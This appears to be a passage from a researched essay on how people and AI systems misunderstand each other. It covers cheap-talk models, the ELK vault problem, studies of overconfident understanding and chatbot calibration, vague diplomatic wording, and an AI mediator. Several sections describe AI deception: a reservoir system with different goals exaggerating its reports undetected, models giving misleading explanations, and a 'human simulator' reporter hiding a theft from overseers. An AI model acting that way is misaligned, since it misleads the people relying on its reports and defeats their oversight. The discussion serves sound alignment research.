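The bias determines how many intervals there can be. Call the boundaries between them $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on. When $m$ is exactly at a boundary $a_i$, the speaker must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Its preferred action, $a_i+b$, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints:

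$$a_i+b=\frac12\left(\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i}{2}+\frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$a_{i+1}-a_i=(a_i-a_{i-1})+4b$$

so each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. With $N$ intervals, these extra lengths add up to $2bN(N-1)$, and they must leave some room on a scale of length 1.

When $b=1/20$, the extra lengths take up 0.6 of the scale with three intervals and would take up 1.2 with four, so at most three messages are possible. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three intervals puts the boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The system can tell the council that the summer will be wet, middling or dry, but "dry" covers more than half of all possible summers. When $b$ is 1/4 or more, even two intervals won't fit, and no message carries any information.

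Both sides lose from this. With three messages, the council's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing and zero if the reports are exact and honest. Exact and honest reports would also reduce the system's loss from about 0.018 to 0.0025. The system would therefore do better if it could commit in advance to telling the truth, but once it knows how dry the summer will be, it would rather exaggerate. This is another commitment problem, and a better translator can't solve it.

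The model assumes the council knows about the bias. If the council wrongly believes the system shares its goals exactly, it will accept 0.55 when the truth is 0.50 and set slightly stricter limits than it would have chosen. It could do this every summer without suspecting that the system has a different goal, unless it compared the reports with the weather that followed.

*Noisy talk* shows that, in this version of the model, adding a little random error to the messages can make the parties better off for almost every size of bias. A listener who allows for errors reacts less strongly to each message, which can give the speaker less reason to distort it.

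Checking what the speaker says is a more practical remedy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose the system can prove how dry the summer will be, the council knows that it can, and the system always wants the council to expect the driest summer possible. The system will offer proof in the driest cases. The council can then infer from silence that the summer isn't one of those, so the system will also offer proof in the next driest cases, and so on. The council ends up learning how dry the summer will be, even though the system's goals haven't changed.

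### A translator that learns what readers expect

A translator with no goals of its own can also hide a difference in goals, if its training rewards translations that look right to a human reader. Oktar and colleagues raise a related worry about language models. Training on human ratings rewards answers close to the raters' own judgements, so the model's answers diverge less from those judgements. But the concepts behind the answers may stay the same, and any remaining mismatch then becomes harder to detect.

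In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models ambiguous crime stories with two suspicious characters. The models consistently blamed the character from a group that people often stereotype as criminal, even when the researchers swapped the characters' race and gender. When asked to explain, the models pointed to irrelevant details in the story. Those models are now old, but the study shows how a plausible explanation can conceal what influenced an answer.

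*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many possible plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it.

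To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in those cases:

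- A **direct translator** finds out where the system's internal state places the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain sight | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
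| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The third case can't appear in the training examples, because people would label it wrongly. In the first two, the reporters give identical answers, so training doesn't favor the direct translator. It may even favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 1 example in 100, the human simulator can copy the mistake and match every label, while the direct translator matches only 99 of the 100.

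Christiano and colleagues tested each proposed solution by looking for a plausible situation in which it would fail. One proposal is for a person to operate the vault, secretly fool the camera and then supply the correct label. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could find. The operator uses number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will give a wrong answer in training. But a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred, will answer correctly in training and still miss a trick no person could have thought of.

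AI assistants could teach people more about such tricks, but some knowledge may be much easier to acquire by training a network to predict the camera's video than by getting people to understand it. The vault's system might exploit a fact about transistors that nobody has had time to learn. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the video best, but that model might not include the concepts of a diamond or a thief. They would then have excellent predictions but no way to use them to answer the question they care about. This is a mismatch between people's concepts and those of the best available model.

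Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state, since a human simulator only needs the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without translating it.

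These counterexamples show what could happen but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way for a network to answer, since the system must already represent what is happening in order to predict the video. They looked for the worst case because a method that works on current systems might fail on much more capable ones, perhaps with little warning. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards solving the problem or understanding why it is hard.

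The worst-case form of the problem still appears to be open in late 2026. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid one part of it, because most of their training doesn't depend on human approval. But their training starts from guesses by a model that has seen only the text, much as a human simulator relies only on the video. The experiment with false descriptions showed that later training may not correct a bad start.

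Researchers had planted the secrets that the autoencoders recovered from the models, so they knew the answers and could score the results. In the vault, nobody would know that the diamond was gone, so nobody could tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a simple way to find out whether a dispute is only about words. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once the people arguing distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

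Many words are harder to define than "go round", so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't depend on definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and that forms part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If there isn't, the dispute is probably only verbal.

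Once each side has defined the word, they can replace it with numbered versions. At the reservoir, "safe₁" could mean that the town and the farms get all the water they need, and "safe₂" that the reservoir stays at least 40 per cent full. The council and the system can agree that both conditions can be met together in an ordinary week but not in a drought. The council can then ask which one the system will give up. If the system answers that it will give up safe₂ now that it knows what the council meant, they disagreed only about the word. If it answers that it will cut off the farms to protect safe₂, they disagree about a goal, which no definition of "safe" will resolve.

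This is useful even when the two sides aren't quarrelling. Chalmers also describes merely verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence only because they understand a key word differently. The council and the system had this kind of agreement in every ordinary week.

The method would also have been useful at Waitangi. With "sovereignty" and *kawanatanga* both banned, the rangatira might have asked who would make and enforce law among Māori on Māori land. The Tribunal described the sovereignty that the rangatira kept in almost these terms, as authority to make and enforce law over their people and territories. But the method would have depended on Hobson answering honestly, and a clear answer might have led some rangatira not to sign.

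The parties to an agreement can't always ignore a disputed word in it. Chalmers accepts that words matter in laws, contracts and promises. If two people disagree about whether a payment was for "an argument" or mere contradiction, someone has to decide what "argument" means to settle who owes what. New Zealand's courts and Parliament can't drop the words of the treaty either, because those words record what each side promised.

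The method may also run out of words. Suppose one person thinks an act is right only if it respects certain duties, and another thinks it is right only if it has the best consequences. With "right" banned, they can argue about what people "ought" to do. With "ought" banned too, they may find no sentence left to dispute, although their disagreement seems as real as before. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute. (Some philosophers doubt that any concept is more basic than the rest in this way.)

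The council and the system could disagree about whether the farms ought to bear the risk of a drought, and have no more basic terms in which to explain what they mean by "ought". This is less serious for them than for philosophers, because they can still compare what each would do with the gates. The council can discover that the system would close them at 40 per cent without using the word "ought".

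More seriously, the method relies on truthful answers. A system that gains by exaggerating can exaggerate in the new vocabulary too. If the answers come from a human simulator, banning the word "safe" will make no difference, because the simulator will report whatever it predicts the council would believe about the farms' water. The council would have to test the answers against releases in a trial drought, or against evidence that doesn't pass through the same translator.

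The method also helps only if somebody thinks to use it. People tend to ask what a word means after it has caused trouble, and "safe" caused the council none in 500 ordinary weeks. Each week without a quarrel could easily have made the council more confident that it understood the system, though those weeks gave it no evidence about what the system would do in a drought.

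## Why do people believe they have understood when they have not?

People can become sure they understand someone on even weaker grounds than the council's 500 quiet weeks. In one experiment, Americans who knew no Chinese heard short Mandarin phrases with an English version in front of them. They thought they had worked out the speaker's meaning about two-thirds of the time, but they were right about one-third of the time.

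### Four meanings for one phrase

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau, Geipel and colleagues, 2022) first tested 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers. One person in each pair, the speaker, received an ambiguous phrase and four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express suspicion of infidelity, suspicion that the other person was planning a surprise, anger at someone who was half an hour late, or ordinary curiosity. The researchers chose one meaning at random, and the speaker tried to convey it by voice alone, sitting back to back with the listener, who then picked one of the four. Each pair did this with twelve phrases, and both people had an incentive to succeed. Later, 120 Americans listened to recordings of the same speakers and chose among the same meanings in English.

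Random guessing would give the right meaning 25 per cent of the time. The Chinese listeners were right 44 per cent of the time but believed they were right 85 per cent of the time. The speakers believed that these listeners had understood them 70 per cent of the time. The Americans were right 35 per cent of the time, so they must have learned something from the tone of voice, but they believed they were right 65 per cent of the time. The speakers expected the Americans to do worse than the Chinese listeners but still overestimated them, believing that they had understood 50 per cent of the time.

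A common explanation for why speakers wrongly believe they have been understood is that they know what they mean and so can't hear how ambiguous they sound. Someone who writes a sarcastic email, for example, "hears" the sarcasm while typing it. This can't explain why listeners wrongly believe they have understood, because they didn't know the intended meaning.

Confidence was also only weakly correlated with accuracy, at 0.17 for the Chinese listeners and 0.23 for the speakers. In 61 per cent of the exchanges in a shared language, both people thought they had succeeded, and in 48 per cent of those cases they were wrong. Multiplying these two figures shows that in about 29 per cent of these exchanges, the two people misunderstood each other and neither would have seen a reason to check. Those cases make up roughly half of all the misunderstandings.

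The listeners couldn't ask questions, so the results apply more directly to emails and voicemails than to conversation. Lau and colleagues accept this but doubt that conversation removes the problem. They cite a 2010 study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 per cent of the patients, the incoming intern didn't identify the information that the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns thought the handovers had gone well.

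Feedback can be ambiguous too. A man called Y. Bassok phoned a travel agent, who asked for his first initial and surname. He said "Y", and she explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realised that she had heard "why", explained that Y was his initial, and spelled his surname. The agent apparently took the last two letters for "OK", because the ticket she sent was in the name of Y. Bass.

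### More familiar, more mistaken

Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, found that people who understand some of a speaker's language are worse at judging how much they have missed. They played recordings of twelve ambiguous sentences to 116 Italian speakers and 296 Mandarin speakers. Half of each group heard Spanish and half heard a dialect from northern Jiangsu in China, which is related to Mandarin. Nobody in either group knew the language they heard. A third group, of native Spanish speakers, heard the Spanish recordings.

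| Listeners | Language they heard | Meanings they got right | Meanings they thought they got right | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian speakers | Spanish | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| Italian speakers | Jiangsu dialect | 26% | 54% | 28 |
| Mandarin speakers | Jiangsu dialect | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| Mandarin speakers | Spanish | 32% | 77% | 45 |
| Spanish speakers | Spanish | 42% | 89% | 48 |

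The Mandarin speakers were no better at the related dialect than at Spanish, but they were more confident about it. The same recordings were in a familiar language for one group and an unfamiliar language for the other, so differences in how clearly the speakers spoke can't alone explain the result.

The Italian and Mandarin speakers also saw a translation of each sentence in their own language before they heard it, so they knew what the words meant. They still usually got the speaker's intention wrong. The researchers had removed the context that would normally help, so these error rates don't apply to everyday translation. But the familiar sound of the related language seems to have made listeners more confident, even though it gave them little new information about what the words meant.

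Ren and colleagues think confidence explains the effect, because the difference between the languages was no longer detectable once they controlled for each listener's confidence. This is weak evidence about the cause, because they measured confidence without changing it, and "How sure are you?" is almost the same question as "Do you think you were right?" The difficulty of the task may also explain part of the overestimation in every group, since people who get only four in ten right have more room to guess too high than too low. But difficulty can't explain why the Italians overestimated themselves more with Spanish, which was the easier language for them.

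### Imagining or asking

A common piece of advice for understanding other people is to put yourself in their place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described some tests of this advice to 336 people, and 68 per cent predicted that it would make judgements more accurate. The researchers then ran 25 experiments with tasks such as reading emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and predicting a partner's preferences. Overall, people who tried to take the other person's perspective did slightly worse than those who didn't.

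The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner questions, in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Random guessing would get about three exactly right. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

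| What the predictor did first | Predictions exactly right | Predictions they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being the partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking improved predictions, but only for the statements the couples discussed. The predictors who asked about half the list were no better than the others on the remaining statements. They also didn't seem to notice how much asking had helped, since their confidence ratings were about the same as everyone else's.

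Counting only exact matches understates how useful the predictions were, because a prediction one point away on the scale still helps. On average, predictors who used any strategy they liked were off by 1.46 points, those who imagined being their partner by 1.71, and those who asked about everything by 0.88. Some of the improvement may have come from persuasion, since couples who discussed all the statements ended up with more similar opinions. These partners also had no obvious reason to mislead each other, unlike a speaker who gains by exaggerating.

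People aren't always overconfident. In the first fifteen experiments, which mostly involved judging strangers, participants underestimated how well they had done. Eyal and colleagues suggest that later participants, including the couples, were more confident because they knew more about the people they were judging.

### What readers make of a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's user often has only the text to go on. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave "true". The 301 participants never saw these numbers.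 Each read the model's answers to 40 questions, most with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

To measure how far confidence was from the truth, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that were right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\right|$$

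ECE stands for expected calibration error, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. If someone gives every answer a 90 per cent chance of being right and only 60 per cent are right, the error is 0.3. The error was about 0.29 for people judging GPT-3.5, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their error was much larger than the models' own, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap.

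The researchers also tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people reading ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence scores therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations mostly did not convey.

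Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest were about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People scored 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

The calibration gap may be a different size in ordinary use. The researchers wanted a wide range of model confidence, so they chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Anyone who expected normal performance would therefore look overconfident. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, which could bring people's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy without making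 them better at noticing the remaining mistakes.

### Models that seldom ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined how often either side asks what the other meant in three collections of conversations. People talked to OpenAI's models in two of them, WildChat and Bing Chat, and to a person playing the assistant in the third, MultiWOZ. A language model labelled each message by its purpose, such as asking for clarification or correcting a misunderstanding, and its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well on a sample.

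The models clarified something in 2 per cent of their turns, compared with 6 per cent for their users. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models clarify a third as often as people. But the human assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns, so the difference between models and users may have more to do with the assistant's role than with whether the assistant is a machine.

Other differences are harder to explain that way. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, and the human assistants in 5 per cent. Users of the models rephrased their requests or corrected misunderstandings in about 23 per cent of their turns, compared with about 7 per cent for people talking to a human assistant. However, the three collections are difficult to compare directly because they involve different tasks.

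Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In WildChat, the chance that a message signalled a misunderstanding was 12 per cent at the start of a conversation, but 30 per cent straight after another such message. One misunderstanding may cause the next, or some requests may be hard enough to go wrong repeatedly.

The researchers then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real requests. Some needed a question before any useful answer was possible, such as "I need to remove a heart". The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a clarifying or follow-up question in about 2 per cent of the cases that called for one. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was necessary.

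Predicting what the user would do next helped. The researchers trained a small model to forecast, from the request alone, whether the user would soon have to correct, clarify or add something. Its forecasts were only modestly better than chance. But another small model scored 54 per cent on RIFTS when the researchers instructed it to ask a question wherever the first model predicted a problem, compared with an average of 23 per cent for models without this help. The score overstates the benefit, because similar forecasts had decided which requests went into the test. It also counts whether the model asked, which doesn't show that it then understood the user better.

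Later work suggests that the problem has continued. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that ten models tended to answer too early and did much worse as conversations got longer. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a training method that improved both the models' questions and the accuracy of their final answers. But asking is only useful if the model uses the reply. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) warns that a model can receive the right information, acknowledge it and still give an answer based on its old interpretation. A user who sees the acknowledgement may then stop checking. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises a similar concern, that answering a model's questions may make people feel understood and so less likely to check what it says next.

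### How a misunderstanding survives

These experiments suggest that people treat easy-to-follow words as evidence that they share the speaker's meaning, and that neither side has a reason to check if nothing goes wrong straight away.

The evidence for the first part is fairly good. A familiar language and a longer explanation both raised people's confidence more than their understanding, and in both cases the researchers controlled which version people received. But familiarity and length aren't quite the same as fluency. A better test would have a chatbot give people the same content in fluent and clumsy versions. If fluency does have this effect, it would also make people too trusting of a polished but partly invented description of an activation, or of a correct definition from a model that can't apply it.

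The second part is mostly an inference. The Mandarin experiment showed that two people often both believe they have communicated successfully when they haven't, but it ended before they could find out. Conversation logs can't supply the missing evidence, because they record a repair only when someone has noticed a misunderstanding. When nobody notices, the log looks like that of a successful conversation. Mr Bassok's error was discovered because he had a ticket to read.

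### Can people learn how sure to be?

Steyvers and colleagues provide some support for the more optimistic view that confidence can be calibrated. When they had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", people adjusted their confidence in the right direction. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements people had made after reading explanations with matching wording. Both the calibration gap and the gap in telling right answers from wrong ones shrank.

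But people's own answers didn't improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, and chose the same answer as the model in 82 per cent of cases. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or put off the decision. The model's confidence also concerned whether its answer was right, not whether it had understood what the person wanted. The reservoir system could state its uncertainty about the rain perfectly and still give no warning that it might have the wrong meaning of "safe".

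There is less evidence for restating. Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots acknowledge requests too readily, often by repeating parts of them, which gives users a false sense that the model has understood. Explaining something in detail is more demanding than repeating it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips, and that trying to explain how a device works can expose this. But understanding a device doesn't involve working out what someone means, and none of the experiments described here asked listeners to put a speaker's meaning into their own words for the speaker to check.

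Even a perfectly calibrated listener would not know which of her answers were wrong. An Italian listener who got 40 per cent of the Spanish speaker's meanings right, and knew that she had, would know that about seven of her twelve answers were wrong. She would have to ask the speaker which ones, as some of the couples asked each other.

The council could measure its overconfidence by predicting what the reservoir system will do in simulated weeks, recording how sure it is of each prediction, and comparing that confidence with how often it is right. The simulated weeks would have to include droughts, since the couples improved only on the statements they had discussed.

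## Can leaving a disagreement vague keep the peace?

The council might learn from simulated droughts that the reservoir system would cut off the farms. That would start a quarrel over something that would never happen if the next twenty summers were wet. Diplomats often avoid such quarrels by writing agreements that each side can read in its own way. Some crises may even have ended peacefully because one side was wrong about the other.

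### When a mistake prevents a war

In 1982 the political scientist Arthur Stein published the article "When Misperception Matters", which he later expanded into a chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990). He observed that scholars often blamed misperception for wars but never credited it with peace. He argued that a false belief about what the other side wants changes the outcome only if it changes what somebody does. A country with a dominant strategy, one that serves it best whatever the other side does, would act the same way if it knew the truth. Stein's example is the US–Japan crisis of 1940–41. On his reading, both countries preferred war to compromise. Each may have been surprised when the other didn't back down, but neither would have chosen differently if it had known the other's preferences.

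False beliefs matter when a country's best choice depends on what it expects the other side to do. In the game of chicken, each side wants the other to yield, but would rather yield than fight. Stein considers a case in which B wrongly thinks that A would rather fight than yield. This table ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| Outcome | A's real ranking | A's ranking, as B imagines it | B's ranking |
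|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A stands firm and B yields | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A yields and B stands firm | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both stand firm, and there is a war | 1 | 2 | 1 |

B expects A to stand firm whatever B does, because on the ranking B imagines, A does better by standing firm both if B yields (4 rather than 3) and if B doesn't (2 rather than 1). B must then choose between yielding, which it ranks 2, and war, which it ranks 1, so it yields and there is no war.

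If B knew A's real ranking, each side would try to make the other yield, and either might do so. Suppose each outcome's rank is also its value, and one side expects the other to yield with probability $q$. Standing firm is then worth $4q+(1-q)=1+3q$, and yielding is worth $3q+2(1-q)=2+q$. The two are equal when $q$ is one half. If each side stands firm half the time, they go to war a quarter of the time and get 2.5 each on average. B's mistake removes the risk of war, but A gets 4 and B, whom Stein calls an "unknowing altruist", gets only 2.

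A therefore has a reason to encourage the mistake. Stein suggests this may have happened in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If the United States was not prepared to go to war over the Soviet missiles, then the Soviets' mistaken belief that it would fight helped end the crisis.

Other mistakes cause wars. Two countries may fight because one mistakes the other for an aggressor, even though each would cooperate if the other did. Only someone who understands what both sides want can tell which mistakes are safe to leave alone. The peace that a mistake preserves may also be brief. Stein says Neville Chamberlain's mistake at Munich in 1938 was to believe Hitler's assurance that he had no further demands. That mistake averted a war that year, but Britain and Germany were at war the next.

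### "Acknowledges" in Chinese

Vague wording can keep two sides from fighting without either being mistaken. The United States and China issued the Shanghai Communiqué during President Nixon's visit to China in February 1972. The United States still had diplomatic relations with the government in Taiwan, which, like the one in Beijing, claimed to be the government of all China. In 1979, the United States and China established full relations with a second communiqué.

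The English wording below comes from the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013) and the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Communique of the United States of America and the People's Republic of China* (1979). The Chinese verbs come from *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (Oksenberg, 1979), a memorandum by a China specialist on President Carter's staff.

| | What the United States says in English | Chinese verb for "acknowledges" | Usual meaning of the verb |
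|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | It "acknowledges" that all Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it, and "does not challenge that position" | *renshi dao* (认识到) | To realise or be aware of |
| 1979 | It "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it | *chengren* (承认) | To admit, acknowledge or recognise |

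The 1972 wording let the United States acknowledge China's claim to Taiwan without agreeing that Taiwan belonged to China. Washington could start dealing with Beijing, and Beijing could point out that Washington had agreed not to challenge its claim. The wording left open who should govern Taiwan and what the United States would do if Beijing tried to take it by force.

Both governments knew this, and each set out its own position on Taiwan in a separate passage of the communiqué. The vagueness probably misled other people more. According to PBS, the American public broadcaster, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger privately assured the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that they meant to open full relations as soon as possible and were willing to sacrifice Taiwan to do so. People in Taiwan who read the communiqué could not have known this.

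The 1979 verb is different because the White House didn't know about it. The Chinese text uses *chengren* both where the English says that the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing and where the English uses a weaker verb for the claim to Taiwan, so Chinese readers don't see the difference in strength.

Oksenberg wrote in a memorandum on 3 January 1979 that the White House had worked entirely from the English text. In notes to the memorandum, State Department historians explain that the American mission in Beijing had learned of the new verb on 15 December but hadn't told Washington. Chinese officials had said that the choice made no substantive difference, and several dictionaries seemed to support them. The negotiations were also secret, and the announcement was imminent.

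Oksenberg expected linguists to say that *chengren* was the stronger verb. He planned to reply that both governments had worked from the English text, that the United States had signed nothing, and that the British had also translated *chengren* as "acknowledge" in their own communiqués. The encyclopedia article *Joint Communiqué on the Establishment of Diplomatic Relations* reports that Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, later told a Senate hearing that the English text was the binding one.

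So both governments now knew about a difference that Washington had missed. Oksenberg's memorandum came less than three weeks after the mission learned of the verb, and the United States could state its own reading before Beijing acted on the other one. At Waitangi, by contrast, many chiefs learned how the Crown read the treaty only when it acted on that reading.

The United States and China haven't fought over Taiwan since 1972, but the wording isn't the only reason. A war would have done both countries enormous harm, and trade soon gave them more to lose. It's safer to say that the wording let them establish relations decades before they could have agreed about Taiwan. The people of Taiwan, whose future the communiqués left open, had no say in either text.

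### Agreeing on an act without agreeing on the reason

In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the theory that justifies it. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species because she believes people have duties to other species, and another because the species might yield a medicine. Both can support a law that specifies exactly what hunters may not do, without settling whose reason is better.

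Sunstein thought judges often reach decisions this way. He believed it let people with deep differences live under the same rules, and that it showed respect, because a court can rule against someone without declaring her whole outlook mistaken. He also described the reverse, in which people accept a broad principle such as free speech but disagree about what it requires. The communiqués are closer to this second kind, since the two governments agreed on some wording but disagreed about what followed from it.

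Agreeing on one action doesn't settle what to do next. Suppose the council and the reservoir's AI system agree to install a second pump. The council's goal is to get water to the farms faster, while the system's is to refill the reservoir faster after a dry spell. They can agree on the pump without discussing these goals, but in August they will disagree about whether to pump water to the farms or into the reservoir.

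Judges can deal with this by deciding the next case when it comes. The council could do the same if it controlled the pump. But if the system runs the pump, it will decide the next case according to its own reasons, perhaps within seconds and without telling anyone there was a decision to make. Sunstein's kind of agreement is therefore riskier when one party will carry it out alone.

### Who knows that the question is open?

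Governments that know what they have left unsettled can avoid acts that would force them to settle it, or at least prepare for the argument. If only one side sees the disagreement, it can take advantage of the other, as A could with B. If neither sees it, each relies on a promise that the other doesn't think it made, and when the disagreement comes out, both are likely to suspect bad faith.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, report a similar contrast in mathematical models of conflict over time. Public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. Suppose Sparta mistakes an Athenian naval build-up for a threat. If Athens knows this, it can try to calm Sparta's fears. But if Athens believes Sparta sees the ships as harmless, it will take any Spartan countermeasure for unprovoked aggression and respond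 in kind. These models are about misread actions, so they support the point about vague agreements only by analogy.

Even when both sides know a question is open, the side that expects to grow weaker may force a decision early, because of the same commitment problem that can lead a declining power to attack.

A translator can also remove vagueness that people rely on. In *AI as Relational Translator* (2026), Xiao and Calvo discuss software that would help East Asian migrants and the people around them understand each other. They point out that silence and indirect speech can protect people from losing face, and call this "protective ambiguity". They distinguish mistranslation, which gets the meaning wrong, from over-translation, which spells out something the speaker had reason to leave unsaid.

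A grandmother may say "I'm fine" when she isn't, and her daughter may know this and bring soup without mentioning it. Software that told the daughter "your mother is unhappy" would be accurate, but it might embarrass them both. If the daughter believed her mother was fine, the same message could be valuable. The software would have to tell these two situations apart when the mother's words are the same in both. Xiao and Calvo suggest that such software should offer interpretations as guesses, ask for confirmation and let people turn the translation off. They make these suggestions in a position paper and haven't tested them in an experiment.

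### A machine that writes group statements

Google DeepMind has tested an AI mediator on thousands of people. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

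1. About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The program combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winning drafts.
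4. The participants rank these themselves, then privately write criticisms of the one that comes top.
5. The program uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. The participants rank them and choose between the best original and the best revision.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to rival the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced diplomat. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. Revisions that used the criticisms did better than those that ignored them.

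The researchers also asked people before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a separate sentence, such as "Taxes are too high". They measured a group's agreement as the percentage of people on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. On average, it rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger raises this measure by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equal to one person making that move in every fifth group. When people read each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't change.

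A minority can have considerable influence on a group's statement and still lose members to the majority. The average minority made up 29 per cent of its group. Using a numerical measure of where each text stood between the two sides, the researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But participants' own views tended to shift towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in only 20 to 26 per cent.

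A representative sample of 200 people then took part in a virtual citizens' assembly on nine questions. Agreement rose there too, and on five questions opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

### Agreement or acceptable wording?

After each round, participants said whether their views had changed and which text now expressed them best. In one set of groups, they reported no change 60 per cent of the time, yet 67 per cent of the time they chose the group's statement over their original opinion. These figures add up to 127 per cent, so in at least 27 per cent of cases, people whose views hadn't changed preferred the group's statement to their own. The machine may have expressed their views better than they had, but it may also have written something vague enough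 to fit several views.

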